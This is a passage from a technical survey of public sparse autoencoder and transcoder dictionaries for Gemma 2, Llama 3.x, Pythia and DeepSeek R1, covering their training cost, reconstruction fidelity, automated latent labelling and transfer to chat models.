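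For 16K dictionaries, the training step is so short that copying activations onto the chips takes longer. Data parallelism is faster in this case because each chip needs only its own share of the batch. Lieberum and colleagues recommend splitting the batch just enough that copying takes slightly less time than the training step. For some dictionaries, especially the widest, they used newer TPUv5p chips in groups of four or 16. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the suite's successor, kept the same chip arrangement and shuffling method for its single-layer dictionaries.

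### Fidelity by site, position and type of text

Lieberum and colleagues measured fidelity on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens from the same kind of text as the training data. Delta loss was highest on the residual stream, presumably because every later layer reads from it. This would also explain why replacing the residual stream with its average harms the model far more than replacing one sublayer's output with its average. McDougall and colleagues later found the same pattern across sites in Gemma 3.

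For a 16K dictionary on the residual stream at layer 12 of the 2B model, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists an L0 of 80 and an explained variance of 0.75. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction raises the model's loss from 2.94 to 3.05, a delta loss of 0.11. That increase is much smaller than the missing quarter of the variance might suggest. Removing the activations altogether raises the loss to 12.44, and against that high baseline the dictionary scores a flattering 99% on loss recovered.

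Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the passage. In 128K dictionaries at the middle layer of the 9B model, the error was close to zero at the start and rose quickly over the first few tokens. What happened next depended on the site:

- For attention outputs, the error kept rising but was almost flat after 100 tokens.
- For MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly.
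- For the residual stream, it rose for longer before levelling off.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention does more once there is earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do a lot of local work, such as recognising short sequences of words. Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear effect of position. The flat curves are reassuring because Bloom's dictionaries got much worse beyond 128 tokens, but these tests stopped at 1,024 tokens and Gemma 2 accepts up to 8,192.

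Lieberum and colleagues also measured delta loss on different parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and found that it varied with the type of text. The dictionaries did best on artificially generated mathematics problems, perhaps because these are so formulaic. They did worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages, which Lieberum and colleagues attribute to the dictionaries' mostly English training text. Training a dictionary on multilingual text would test this explanation. Researchers who study Gemma 2 in another language should measure the error on that language before relying on the published averages.

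Lieberum and colleagues also measured how evenly the effect on the model's prediction was spread across the active latents. They weighted each latent's strength by its estimated effect on the score of the correct next token, then calculated how many equally important latents would give the same spread. With ten active latents, this number ranges from 1, when one latent has all the effect, to 10, when all have the same effect. The effect became more spread out as more latents were active, especially on the residual stream. With a high-L0 dictionary, a researcher therefore has more latents to examine and is less likely to find a few that explain the prediction.

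The dictionaries lose negligible fidelity at 16-bit precision, which matters most for circuit analysis because it may require many dictionaries in memory at once. One 128K dictionary per residual-stream layer of the 9B model would take about 158 GB at 32 bits and 79 GB at 16.

### Human and automated ratings of interpretability

The evidence on whether people can understand the latents comes from the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU SAEs with TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, an earlier design that computes whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. They used 81 dictionaries with 128K latents each, 27 of each design, from three layers and three sites of the 9B model, with L0 close to 20, 75 or 150.

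Five people each rated one latent from every dictionary, for a total of 405 ratings. They saw examples of text that activated the latent at different strengths, in random order and without knowing the design. They answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether the latent mostly represented a single concept. The three designs received similar ratings, but with only 135 ratings per design, a difference of less than about ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The raters saw no latents from the 2B model or from the 1M dictionaries.

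An automated test covered far more latents, 1,000 from each of 154 dictionaries. Google's Gemini Flash model wrote a description of each latent from example texts and their activation values. It then used the description to predict the latent's activation on each token, without access to the real values. The predictions correlated with the real values about equally well for all three designs. The correlation was much weaker for a JumpReLU SAE with random weights, though the average was still clearly above zero.

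The scores in this test may overstate how well the descriptions apply to new text, because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions. A description that fitted only those examples could still score well. The comparison between the three designs is fair, since all of them had the same advantage.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found a small group of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and tend to be harder to interpret. These made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary (fewer than 80 of 131,072 latents), but they appear often in lists of active latents because they fire so frequently. McDougall and colleagues eliminated them from the successor suite by adding a penalty for latents that fire too often. Dead latents were rare in the JumpReLU dictionaries, even without an auxiliary loss like OpenAI's AuxK.

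### Licence and download

The dictionaries have a Creative Commons licence (CC-BY-4.0), which lets anyone use, modify and share them, including commercially, if they credit the source. Gemma 2 has a separate custom licence, so researchers who want to run the dictionaries on it must also accept Google's terms.

Google divides the weights among nine repositories by model and site. Users can download individual files, which is useful because a full set is large. In *gemma-scope-9b-pt-att*, the attention dictionaries for layer 9 alone take up 28.5 GB. Google DeepMind also released Mishax, the software it used to read activations from inside Gemma 2, and a tutorial with code for training new JumpReLU SAEs.

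## Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B

In October 2024, three months after Gemma Scope, a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai released Llama Scope (He et al.), a suite of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B is an open model from Meta with 32 layers and activation vectors of length 4,096. The group trained the whole suite on the base model. Many researchers would rather study the chat version, so it matters whether the dictionaries also work on that version.

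### Coverage and training data

The suite has two widths at four training positions in every layer, which makes 32 × 4 × 2 = 256 dictionaries.

| Position | Input | What the dictionary predicts | 32K width | 128K width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | residual stream after the MLP | the same vector | all layers | all layers |
| A | attention output | the same vector | all layers | all layers, not recommended |
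| M | MLP output | the same vector | all layers | all layers |
| TC (transcoder) | MLP input | MLP output | all layers | all layers |

File names follow this grid, so L15R-8x is the residual-stream dictionary for layer 15 with an expansion factor of 8, or 32,768 latents. The 256 dictionaries contain about 21 million latents in total. That is fewer than Gemma Scope's 30 million, but Llama Scope has transcoders for every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, whereas Google trained them only for Gemma 2 2B. Llama Scope offers one sparsity level per dictionary, so users can't choose between a sparser version and a more accurate one.

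On the download page, He and colleagues advise against using the 128K attention dictionaries because many of their latents are inactive. They had seen the same problem in GPT-2 small and did not know the cause. According to the news page of their training library, *Language-Model-SAEs*, the team traced it in August 2025 mainly to the attention outputs, which vary along far fewer directions than the vectors have dimensions, so a wider dictionary has little more to describe. Llama Scope is licensed under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, but Llama itself comes under Meta's terms.

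Zhengfu He and colleagues trained the Llama Scope autoencoders on 1,024-token passages from SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens, mostly from the web. Google used unpublished text for Gemma Scope, so Llama Scope is easier to compare fairly with a new method, because researchers can train their own autoencoders on text from the same source.

Llama Scope is still in use. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B as a test model because public dictionaries are available for it. Llama Scope has no dictionary for the token embeddings, so the researchers trained one themselves.

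### Three changes to TopK

Llama Scope builds on OpenAI's TopK design but changes how it ranks latents, how training begins and which activation rule the finished dictionary uses.

The first change is to rank latents by $f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the vector that a latent with strength $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ adds to the reconstruction. Ordinary TopK ranks latents by $f_i$ alone. This makes no difference if every direction has length 1, but otherwise it can keep a latent that adds less than one it drops. Suppose one latent has strength 4 and a direction of length 0.5, and another has strength 3 and a direction of length 1. With K = 1, ordinary TopK keeps the first, which adds a vector of length 2, while the ranking used by He and colleagues keeps the second, which adds a vector of length 3.

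This means that the active latents are those that contribute most to the reconstruction. The evidence that it improves a trained dictionary is weak, because He and colleagues suspect a bug in the baseline they compared it with.

The second change is to start with a larger K and lower it to 50 over the first 10% of training. Since latents outside the top K get no gradient, a larger K at the start trains more of them, which should leave fewer dead latents. Gemma Scope used a similar warm-up, gradually raising the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 10,000 steps.

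The third change is that He and colleagues replace the TopK rule with a JumpReLU threshold after training. As with OpenAI's Multi-TopK dictionaries, the number of active latents can then vary from token to token. A researcher tracking one latent through a large body of text also needs to compute only that latent. Under TopK, they would have to compute all 32,768 or 131,072 values to determine whether that latent is in the top K.

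The dictionaries load in their converted form. For instance, the configuration for Neuronpedia's *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K* lists the architecture as JumpReLU, although the dictionary was trained with TopK.

### Hardware, storage and cost

He and colleagues report that a single A100, a data-centre graphics card from Nvidia, is enough to train a dictionary. The arithmetic supports this. A 128K dictionary has two matrices of 131,072 × 4,096 weights, or about 1.07 billion in total. Training with a standard optimiser stores four numbers per weight, which takes about 17 GB at 32 bits. Llama 3.1 8B takes another 16 GB at 16-bit precision. Both fit on one card with room for the activations. The team's library can spread a run over several cards by dividing the batch, the latents or both.

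Each token's activation vector takes 8 KB (4,096 numbers of two bytes each). For teams saving activations before training, He and colleagues suggest about 2 TB of disk and a read speed of about 500 MB per second. Two terabytes hold the vectors of roughly 250 million tokens at one site, and that read speed delivers about 60,000 tokens a second. A university group can afford this much storage, unlike Google's 20 pebibytes. A training run on more tokens than the disk holds would have to refill it during training.

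He and colleagues give no total cost and no number of training tokens, so a full estimate is impossible. The sizes of the dictionaries do allow a cost per token. All 256 together have about 172 billion weights, so at six operations per weight per token, training them takes

$$1.72 \times 10^{11} \times 6 \times 10^9 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations per billion tokens.}$$

This is about a sixtieth of the compute reported for Gemma Scope. It excludes any trial runs and the compute used to generate activations with Llama.

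### Sparsity, fidelity and interpretability

Compared with baseline SAEs, the new recipe cut L0 from about 150 to 50 with equal or better fidelity, which leaves a third as many active latents to read per token on average. The comparison does not show how much each of the recipe's three changes contributed.

About 10% of the latents that He and colleagues sampled were uninterpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues found 24% for SAE latents in a smaller model, but the models and procedures differed, so the gap may not mean much. The wider dictionaries contain latents for concepts that the narrower ones miss, such as Brexit.

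### Longer passages

Llama Scope's dictionaries were trained on 1,024 tokens at a time, while Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000, so they might work poorly on longer contexts. Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries broke down on passages longer than the 128 tokens he had trained them on. The Llama Scope paper reports a much milder effect in its tests on longer contexts, where reconstruction error rose by 12% and L0 went from 50 to 55.

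The rise in L0 is visible only because of the switch to a threshold. With a TopK dictionary, exactly 50 latents would have stayed active and the whole change would have appeared as error. A 12% increase is tolerable for most purposes, but it is an average. A latent for something specific to long documents, such as a reference to a much earlier chapter, could not have formed during training.

### Do base-model dictionaries work on chat models?

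He et al. tested whether dictionaries trained on the base Llama 3.1 8B also work on the instruct model, since chat models would need their own dictionaries if instruction training rearranged the base model's directions. They ran both models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and replaced activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions. The loss rose less on the instruct model (0.090) than on the base model (0.162). These increases mean that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 9% on the instruct model and 15% on the base model.

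Oddly, the dictionaries raised the loss less in the instruct model, which they weren't trained on, than in the base model. He et al. are cautious about this result, with good reason. The instruct model was trained on conversations and the base model wasn't, so their losses on this text differ even before the dictionaries are applied. A small rise in loss also doesn't show that the dictionaries capture whatever is new in the instruct model. The dictionaries transferred successfully except at the last layer.

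Later work found the same exception in other models. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries trained on a base model carried over to its instruction-tuned version at every depth they tested except the deepest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied a last-layer dictionary from Alibaba's Qwen-Scope, trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, to the instruct version, where the dictionary explained only about half of the variance. This is probably because the last layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next word, which instruction training is meant to change.

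The Qwen dictionary was useful despite its poor reconstruction. When the researchers intervened on the latents they had picked out, they flipped the model's behaviour in all 30 test cases. A dictionary can miss half of the activity at a site and still contain the few directions a study needs.

Google's comparison on Gemma 2 9B is more informative than the WildChat test because it includes dictionaries trained on the instruction-tuned model. Lieberum and colleagues had that model write 1,024 responses to prompts from the data used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier Google model. They then reconstructed the activations with both sets of residual-stream dictionaries.

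The base-model set nearly matched the chat-model set on delta loss but did noticeably worse on FVU. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that instruction training mostly strengthens or weakens existing features and adds a few chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. A base-model dictionary would miss the new features, which would raise FVU but hardly change the loss. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, low delta loss is weak evidence that the base-model set captures the chat-specific features a researcher may want to study, such as those involved in refusing requests.

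Transfer also fails outright for some models. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of dictionaries on the base and chat versions of three models. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, each dictionary worked almost as well on the other version as on its own. The dictionaries for the first-generation Gemma 2B did not transfer this well, apparently because the chat version's weights had moved unusually far from the base version's. They tested only a middle layer, so they could not have seen the last-layer problem.

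They also had to leave out the fewer than 1% of tokens whose activation vectors were exceptionally long. Most of these were start-of-text markers, and many of the rest were line breaks. The dictionaries reconstructed them very badly when applied to the other version, and these errors disrupted the model's later predictions even though they affected so few tokens. A user who applies Llama Scope to a chat model should check such tokens separately before trusting an average.

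A small amount of extra training can repair a base model's dictionary for use on the chat model. Kissane and colleagues took their base dictionary for Mistral-7B and trained it for another 5 million tokens on the chat model's activations. Measured on all tokens, the result was sparser than a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens and about as faithful. They did not check whether its latents were as interpretable.

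A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, again found that success depends on the model and on how developers fine-tuned it. A failed transfer may also be only partial. In Gemma 2B, some individual latents seemed to transfer even though the dictionary as a whole performed poorly.

In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that dictionaries for instruct models need different training data. The usual practice, for which they cite Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, is to join documents and cut them into fixed-length blocks. A token can then attend to an unrelated document earlier in its block. Li and colleagues instead fed in whole conversations one at a time, in the model's own chat format. On the 3-billion-parameter instruct version of Llama 3.2, they rated 21.1% of the resulting latents as high quality, compared with 7.0%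 and 10.2% for two versions of the usual method.

All of these dictionaries were trained on the instruct model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show how a base-model dictionary would have done. Each run also used only 41 million tokens, about 1% of the number used for the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries. The advantage might shrink with longer training, but it is still a reason to prefer real conversations over the ordinary text that Kissane and colleagues used when fine-tuning a base dictionary for chat.

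OpenAI researchers relied on transfer in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o and used it to analyze conversations with the post-trained versions. They chose the middle layer, where the evidence for transfer is strongest.

### Dictionaries for a reasoning model

In February 2025, the Fudan team released Llama Scope R1 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* lists residual-stream dictionaries of 32K width. OpenMOSS's download page, *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill*, offers three versions, each trained on 800 million tokens: one on SlimPajama, one on worked mathematics and one on an equal mix of the two. The files total 103 GB, which is the size of 96 dictionaries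 of this width stored as 32-bit numbers, or one per layer for each version. Researchers can compare the versions to see how the training text affects the latents a dictionary learns, but the page has no evaluations. The team has since moved to another model family. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* lists its Llama Scope 2, released in April 2026, which includes sparse replacements for attention layers.

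## EleutherAI's dictionaries and transcoders for Llama 3 and Pythia

EleutherAI, the non-profit institute that trained the Pythia models, had begun publishing dictionaries for Llama 3 8B by July 2024, three months before Llama Scope. Its coverage is much patchier than Google's or Fudan's. EleutherAI also released its training code, which doesn't store activations on disk, and a pipeline that labels latents automatically.

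### What exists, and the gaps

EleutherAI released two sets of SAEs for Llama 3 8B, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x* and *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* (2024). It also released two for Llama 3.1 8B, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* and *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*. The main Pythia sets are *sae-pythia-70m-32k* and *sae-pythia-160m-32k*. For Llama 3.2 1B, EleutherAI released SAEs as *sae-Llama-3.2-1B-131k* and transcoders as *skip-transcoder-Llama-3.2-1B-131k*.

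| Model | Width | Sites and layers | Training text | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, first set | 131,072 (32x) | residual stream, all layers according to the library's documentation | RedPajama 1T sample | MIT |
| Llama 3 8B, second set | 131,072 (32x) | token embeddings; residual stream at odd layers 1 to 29 and at layer 24 | 8.5 billion tokens for layer 24, fewer for the rest | MIT |
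| Llama 3.1 8B, 32x | 131,072 | MLP output at layers 23 and 29 | 8.5 billion tokens | MIT |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64x | 262,144 | residual stream and MLP output at layers 23 and 29 | 8.5 billion tokens | MIT |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | MLPs | 8 billion tokens | no model card |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 32,768 | every MLP output | 8.2 billion tokens | MIT (160M) |

Most of the second Llama 3 set is unfinished. EleutherAI describes only layer 24 as fully trained and the other dictionaries as early checkpoints. It last uploaded those at 7,000 steps and said it would update them as training continued. It apparently never did, since the commit history ends on 16 July 2024 and the notice promising updates was still there in September 2025. Researchers can compare the odd-numbered layers with one another, but any difference between them and layer 24 may be due to layer 24's longer training.

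The Llama 3.1 sets cover only two layers, both in the last third of the network, so researchers can't use them to follow a computation from the start. Llama Scope is better for that. However, EleutherAI's 64x dictionaries are twice as wide as Llama Scope's widest, and they use Multi-TopK, so one dictionary works at several sparsity levels. The 32x set has a fixed K of 128, which gives a researcher 128 active latents to read per token, compared with 50 for Llama Scope.

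EleutherAI's configuration in the Pythia 160M files lists an expansion factor of 32, but 32,768 latents on vectors of length 768 give a factor of about 43. EleutherAI's *Sparse Autoencoders* collection also includes a 65K set for Pythia 410M, sets for Pythia models trained on deduplicated text, and SAEs and skip transcoders for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

### Training without stored activations

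EleutherAI's training library, sparsify, runs the language model on a batch of text, reads the activations at the chosen sites, updates the dictionaries and throws the activations away. Storing the activations of 8.5 billion tokens for one site in Llama 3.1 8B, at two bytes per number, would take

$$8.5 \times 10^9 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 70 \text{ TB,}$$

about 16,000 times the size of a finished 131,072-latent dictionary at 32 bits.

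Whether discarding them wastes computation depends on how many times the model has to run. Running Llama 3.1 8B takes about 16 billion operations per token, and training a dictionary of 131,072 latents takes about 6.4 billion, by the same rules of thumb as for Gemma Scope. The table gives the total in billions of operations per token.

| Job | Computed during training | Stored first | Disk space for storing |
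|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | 22 | 22 | 70 TB |
| 32 dictionaries, one per layer, in one run | 222 | 222 | 2.2 PB |
| Six sparsity levels at one site, in separate runs | 135 | 55 | 70 TB |

Sparsify works best in the second case, because a single pass through Llama supplies activations for every layer. In the third case, rerunning Llama means the job takes about two and a half times as much computation. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* acknowledges this drawback. The library applies the same settings to every site in a run, so six values of K require six runs. Multi-TopK avoids some of this extra computation. An option to save activations was still on the to-do list in version 1.3.0.

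Memory then becomes the tighter limit, since the language model and the dictionaries must fit on the graphics cards together. By default, sparsify copies every dictionary to every card. It can instead assign different layers' dictionaries to different cards, and EleutherAI's example trains a dictionary for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on eight cards, using no more than 48 GB on each. The example loads Llama at 8-bit precision to save memory, so the dictionaries learn from slightly rounded activations.

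### Writing descriptions of latents

The latents in a newly trained dictionary have no labels, and 131,072 are too many to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a pipeline, released as the library Delphi, that uses a language model to label latents from examples.

The pipeline runs the dictionary over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each latent activates. It then prompts Llama 3.1 70B to write a short description of each latent from forty 32-token excerpts, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. A scorer model uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent.

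The choice of excerpts affects the descriptions Llama writes. One latent in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary fired on the word "buffer". Given only the excerpts that activated it most strongly, Llama described it as the concept of something that separates or protects. With excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, the description also included "buff" and "Buffy", and its accuracy on one of the tests rose from 80% to 95%. For another latent, the wider sample led Llama to miss a clear pattern about food and write a useless description about prepositions and articles. On average, descriptions based on the wider sample scored slightly better.

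Some latents get no description because they never fire in the sample. In the 131K Gemma 2 9B dictionary, this happened to 15% of latents on RedPajama text but only 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training data.

### Scoring the descriptions

Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a classifier, which can be too broad, including text where the latent is silent, or too narrow, missing text where it fires. If a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. The older scoring method, simulation, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues used with Gemini Flash, usually relies on passages where the latent is active, so it seldom penalises overly broad descriptions. The newer methods also use passages where the latent is silent.

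| Method | What the scorer does | Cost per 1,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | says which passages activate the latent | $5.90 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | says whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $6.80 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | predicts a strength for each token | $36 to $187 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | compares the meaning of passage and description with a small model | $0.50 | 0.32 |
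| Surprisal | checks whether the description makes a passage easier to predict | not given | 0.34 |

The costs assume 100 passages per latent, with Llama 70B as the scorer for every method except embedding. The human ratings cover only 81 descriptions, so the small differences between the first three methods mean little.

Writing descriptions costs about $200 per million latents, far less than testing them. Describing a 131,072-latent dictionary would cost about $26, while scoring every description by both fuzzing and detection would cost about $1,660. Most studies therefore score a sample. Actual costs can be higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents, $45 of it on scoring. That is about 9 cents per latent, compared with the 1.3 cents expected from the estimates above.

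The median fuzzing score was 76% for the 131K Gemma 2 9B dictionary, 73% for a 16K dictionary, 62% for the model's neurons (counting only the 32 most active on each token) and 55% for an SAE with random weights. Random guessing would score 50%. EleutherAI's 262K dictionaries for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B scored 81%. Descriptions written by Llama 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human scored almost the same on fuzzing and detection.

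Some latents are hard to describe from the text that activates them but have an obvious effect on the model's output. One in Gemma 2 9B makes words about reputation more likely, but its description scored only 60% on detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore added intervention scoring, which strengthens a latent while the model generates text and measures how much easier the description is to guess from the result. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test.

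In an outside check, *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed Delphi's descriptions of 50 latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary and rejected 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the latent was about the model's output, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too wordy. Interpretability researchers then wrote careful descriptions for 27 latents. These scored 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. For one latent, Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a human description that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The scorer seems to handle qualified descriptions poorly, so a high score is better evidence that a description is easy to apply than that it is complete.

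Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise a related problem in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, which is that a low score can result from a flaw in the latent, the description or the scorer. The method has spread anyway. For example, Karvonen and colleagues modelled SAEBench's interpretability test on detection, with only 14 passages per latent.

### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, give a transcoder a linear path that bypasses its latents:

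$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

The first term is an ordinary TopK transcoder. The second term multiplies every token's input by the same matrix. $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ start at zero and $b_2$ starts at the average MLP output, so the transcoder initially predicts that average for every input.

The extra path compensates for a limit on how a few latents can change the output. If the input changes slightly and the same 32 latents stay active, a plain transcoder's output can move in at most 32 independent directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the real MLP's output can move in many more of the 2,304 available. Suppose an MLP halves its input and adds a fixed vector whenever the text mentions a city. A plain transcoder has to use latents to imitate the halving, whereas a skip transcoder can do that with $W_{\text{skip}}$ and use a latent for the city. The matrix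 adds less than 1% to the number of weights in a 131,072-latent transcoder for this model.

The matrix is not sparse, and Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work. It need not hinder circuit tracing, because the path from an earlier latent through the matrix to a later latent has the same strength for every input. They ran no circuit experiments to test this.

EleutherAI compared skip transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, using the same text and K for both. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored descriptions of about 500 latents per dictionary. In the table, K is 32 and each pair of figures gives the SAE first.

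| Model | Width | Fuzzing | Detection | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 74.6%, 86.4% | 70.2%, 80.9% | 1.10%, 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 78.4%, 89.5% | 72.7%, 83.8% | 0.49%, 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 77.2%, 85.7% | 71.7%, 79.4% | 1.50%, 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 80.5%, 84.6% | 75.8%, 79.6% | 1.60%, 0.53% |

A plain transcoder on Pythia 160M scored 85.4% on fuzzing but raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. Most of the interpretability gain therefore comes from predicting the MLP's output from its input, and the linear path mainly improves fidelity. This fits what Lieberum and colleagues found for plain transcoders on Gemma 2 2B.

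The Gemma comparison may overstate the transcoders' advantage. At the four layers tested, the SAEs explained 17% to 22% of the variance in the MLP's output, compared with 67% to 82% for the skip transcoders. EleutherAI trained without an auxiliary loss such as AuxK, and a stronger SAE might have narrowed the gap. At all three Gemma layers with scores for both, the SAEs were slightly better at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a known concept. Results on feature absorption were too noisy to show which design was better.

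Paulo and colleagues recommend replacing SAEs on MLP outputs with skip transcoders. They also suggest training transcoders instead of residual-stream SAEs when covering several layers, because neighbouring residual-stream SAEs learn much the same latents. This second recommendation has less experimental support, since they trained no residual-stream SAEs for comparison. They also could not adapt SAEBench's tests of unlearning and concept removal to transcoders, so it remains unclear how well transcoders work for editing a model's behaviour.

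### What a small non-profit could cover

Open Philanthropy granted EleutherAI about $2.6 million over four years for Nora Belrose's interpretability research, including hiring other researchers, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing power. With this support, EleutherAI finished six dictionaries for Llama 3.1, each trained on as many tokens as Google used for most of its wide Gemma Scope dictionaries. By comparison, Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries and Gemma Scope has more than 400, not counting extra sparsity levels.

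Training the six dictionaries took an estimated $5.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Running Llama once for each of the two sets would bring the total to $8.2 \times 10^{20}$, just over 1% of Gemma Scope's compute. A non-profit could afford to train a few wide dictionaries well, or to cover every MLP in a model as small as Pythia 160M, but covering every site in an 8-billion-parameter model at several sparsity levels took a budget closer to Google's.

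## Goodfire's dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, trained dictionaries for much larger models, but at only one layer of each. It published two for Meta's Llama models on 10 January 2025, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. In April 2025 it added two for DeepSeek R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents these as the first public dictionaries for a "true reasoning model". That wording excludes the distilled 8-billion-parameter model that the Fudan team had covered in February.

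| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, counting from 0 | 19 of 32 | 50 of 80 | 37 of 61 |
| Width | not on the model card | 65,536 | 28,672 (mathematics dictionary) |
| Active latents per token | 91 | 121 | 128 (mathematics dictionary) |
| Training text | LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Goodfire's own reasoning dataset; OpenR1-Math |
| Licence | Llama 3.1 Community License | Llama 3.3 Community License | MIT |

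The width of the 70B dictionary follows from its file size. The download page, Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, lists a single 4.3 GB file of 32-bit numbers. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) gives an activation length of 8,192 for Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture. Each latent therefore needs 8,192 encoder weights and 8,192 decoder weights, at four bytes each:

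$$\frac{4.3 \times 10^9}{2 \times 8{,}192 \times 4} \approx 65{,}600.$$

The nearest power of two is 65,536, an expansion factor of 8. Neuronpedia has a page for latent 65,445, which is consistent with that size. For R1, the settings file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* gives the mathematics dictionary an input length of 7,168, an expansion factor of 4 and a K of 128.

These dictionaries are narrow for such large models. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that narrower and sparser dictionaries than usual worked better for steering, the company's main use for them. The January announcement mentions fidelity tests but gives only L0, so users have to measure the 8B dictionary's reconstruction themselves to compare it with Llama Scope's.

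### Chat data for Llama, reasoning for R1

Goodfire settled on chat data in 2024, while building a steering demo for Llama 3 8B. It used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that training on web text, or on a model without chat training, produced interesting latents that carried over less well to chat. Goodfire's explanation is that many latents that strongly affect behaviour fire on the special markers of the chat format, which web text lacks. For example, a latent that sets the style of the coming reply might fire only on those markers. Li and colleagues later also got better results with real conversations in an experiment on Llama 3.2.

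Goodfire also tried training on a mix of chat, instruction data and web text. The resulting latents were more varied, but more of them were dead or very rarely activated, and the rest seemed worse for steering. Goodfire suspects that a latent becomes interpretable before it becomes accurate enough to steer with. If so, spreading a fixed number of tokens over more concepts leaves each latent undertrained. Goodfire calls this comparison a qualitative impression, so it is weak evidence against using mixed data in a longer training run.

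Ordinary chat logs contain few long chains of reasoning, so Goodfire trained its R1 dictionaries on the model's activations over reasoning datasets. It trained a general dictionary on a dataset it had assembled and a math dictionary on OpenR1-Math, a large public set of mathematical reasoning. The general dictionary learned latents for behaviours such as backtracking, where R1 abandons one approach and tries another.

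### What one layer leaves out

All three layers are about 60% of the way through their models. A dictionary at that depth shows which concepts are present in the residual stream, but not how the model produced them. A user can also change a concept and observe the effect on the output.

Suppose someone asks Llama for the currency of the country whose capital is Nairobi, and a latent for Kenya is active at layer 50. Suppressing that latent would show whether the answer "shilling" depends on it. Without dictionaries at earlier layers, though, the user can't tell whether an earlier latent for Nairobi activated the Kenya latent, or which sublayer linked the two.

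Intervening at a single layer can also limit steering. Goodfire found that some latents in its Llama 3 8B dictionary reliably changed the output, while similar-looking ones had almost no effect. It conjectures that a model may build up a feature over several layers. An intervention at layer 19 would then change only the part present by that point, and later layers would add the rest unaltered.

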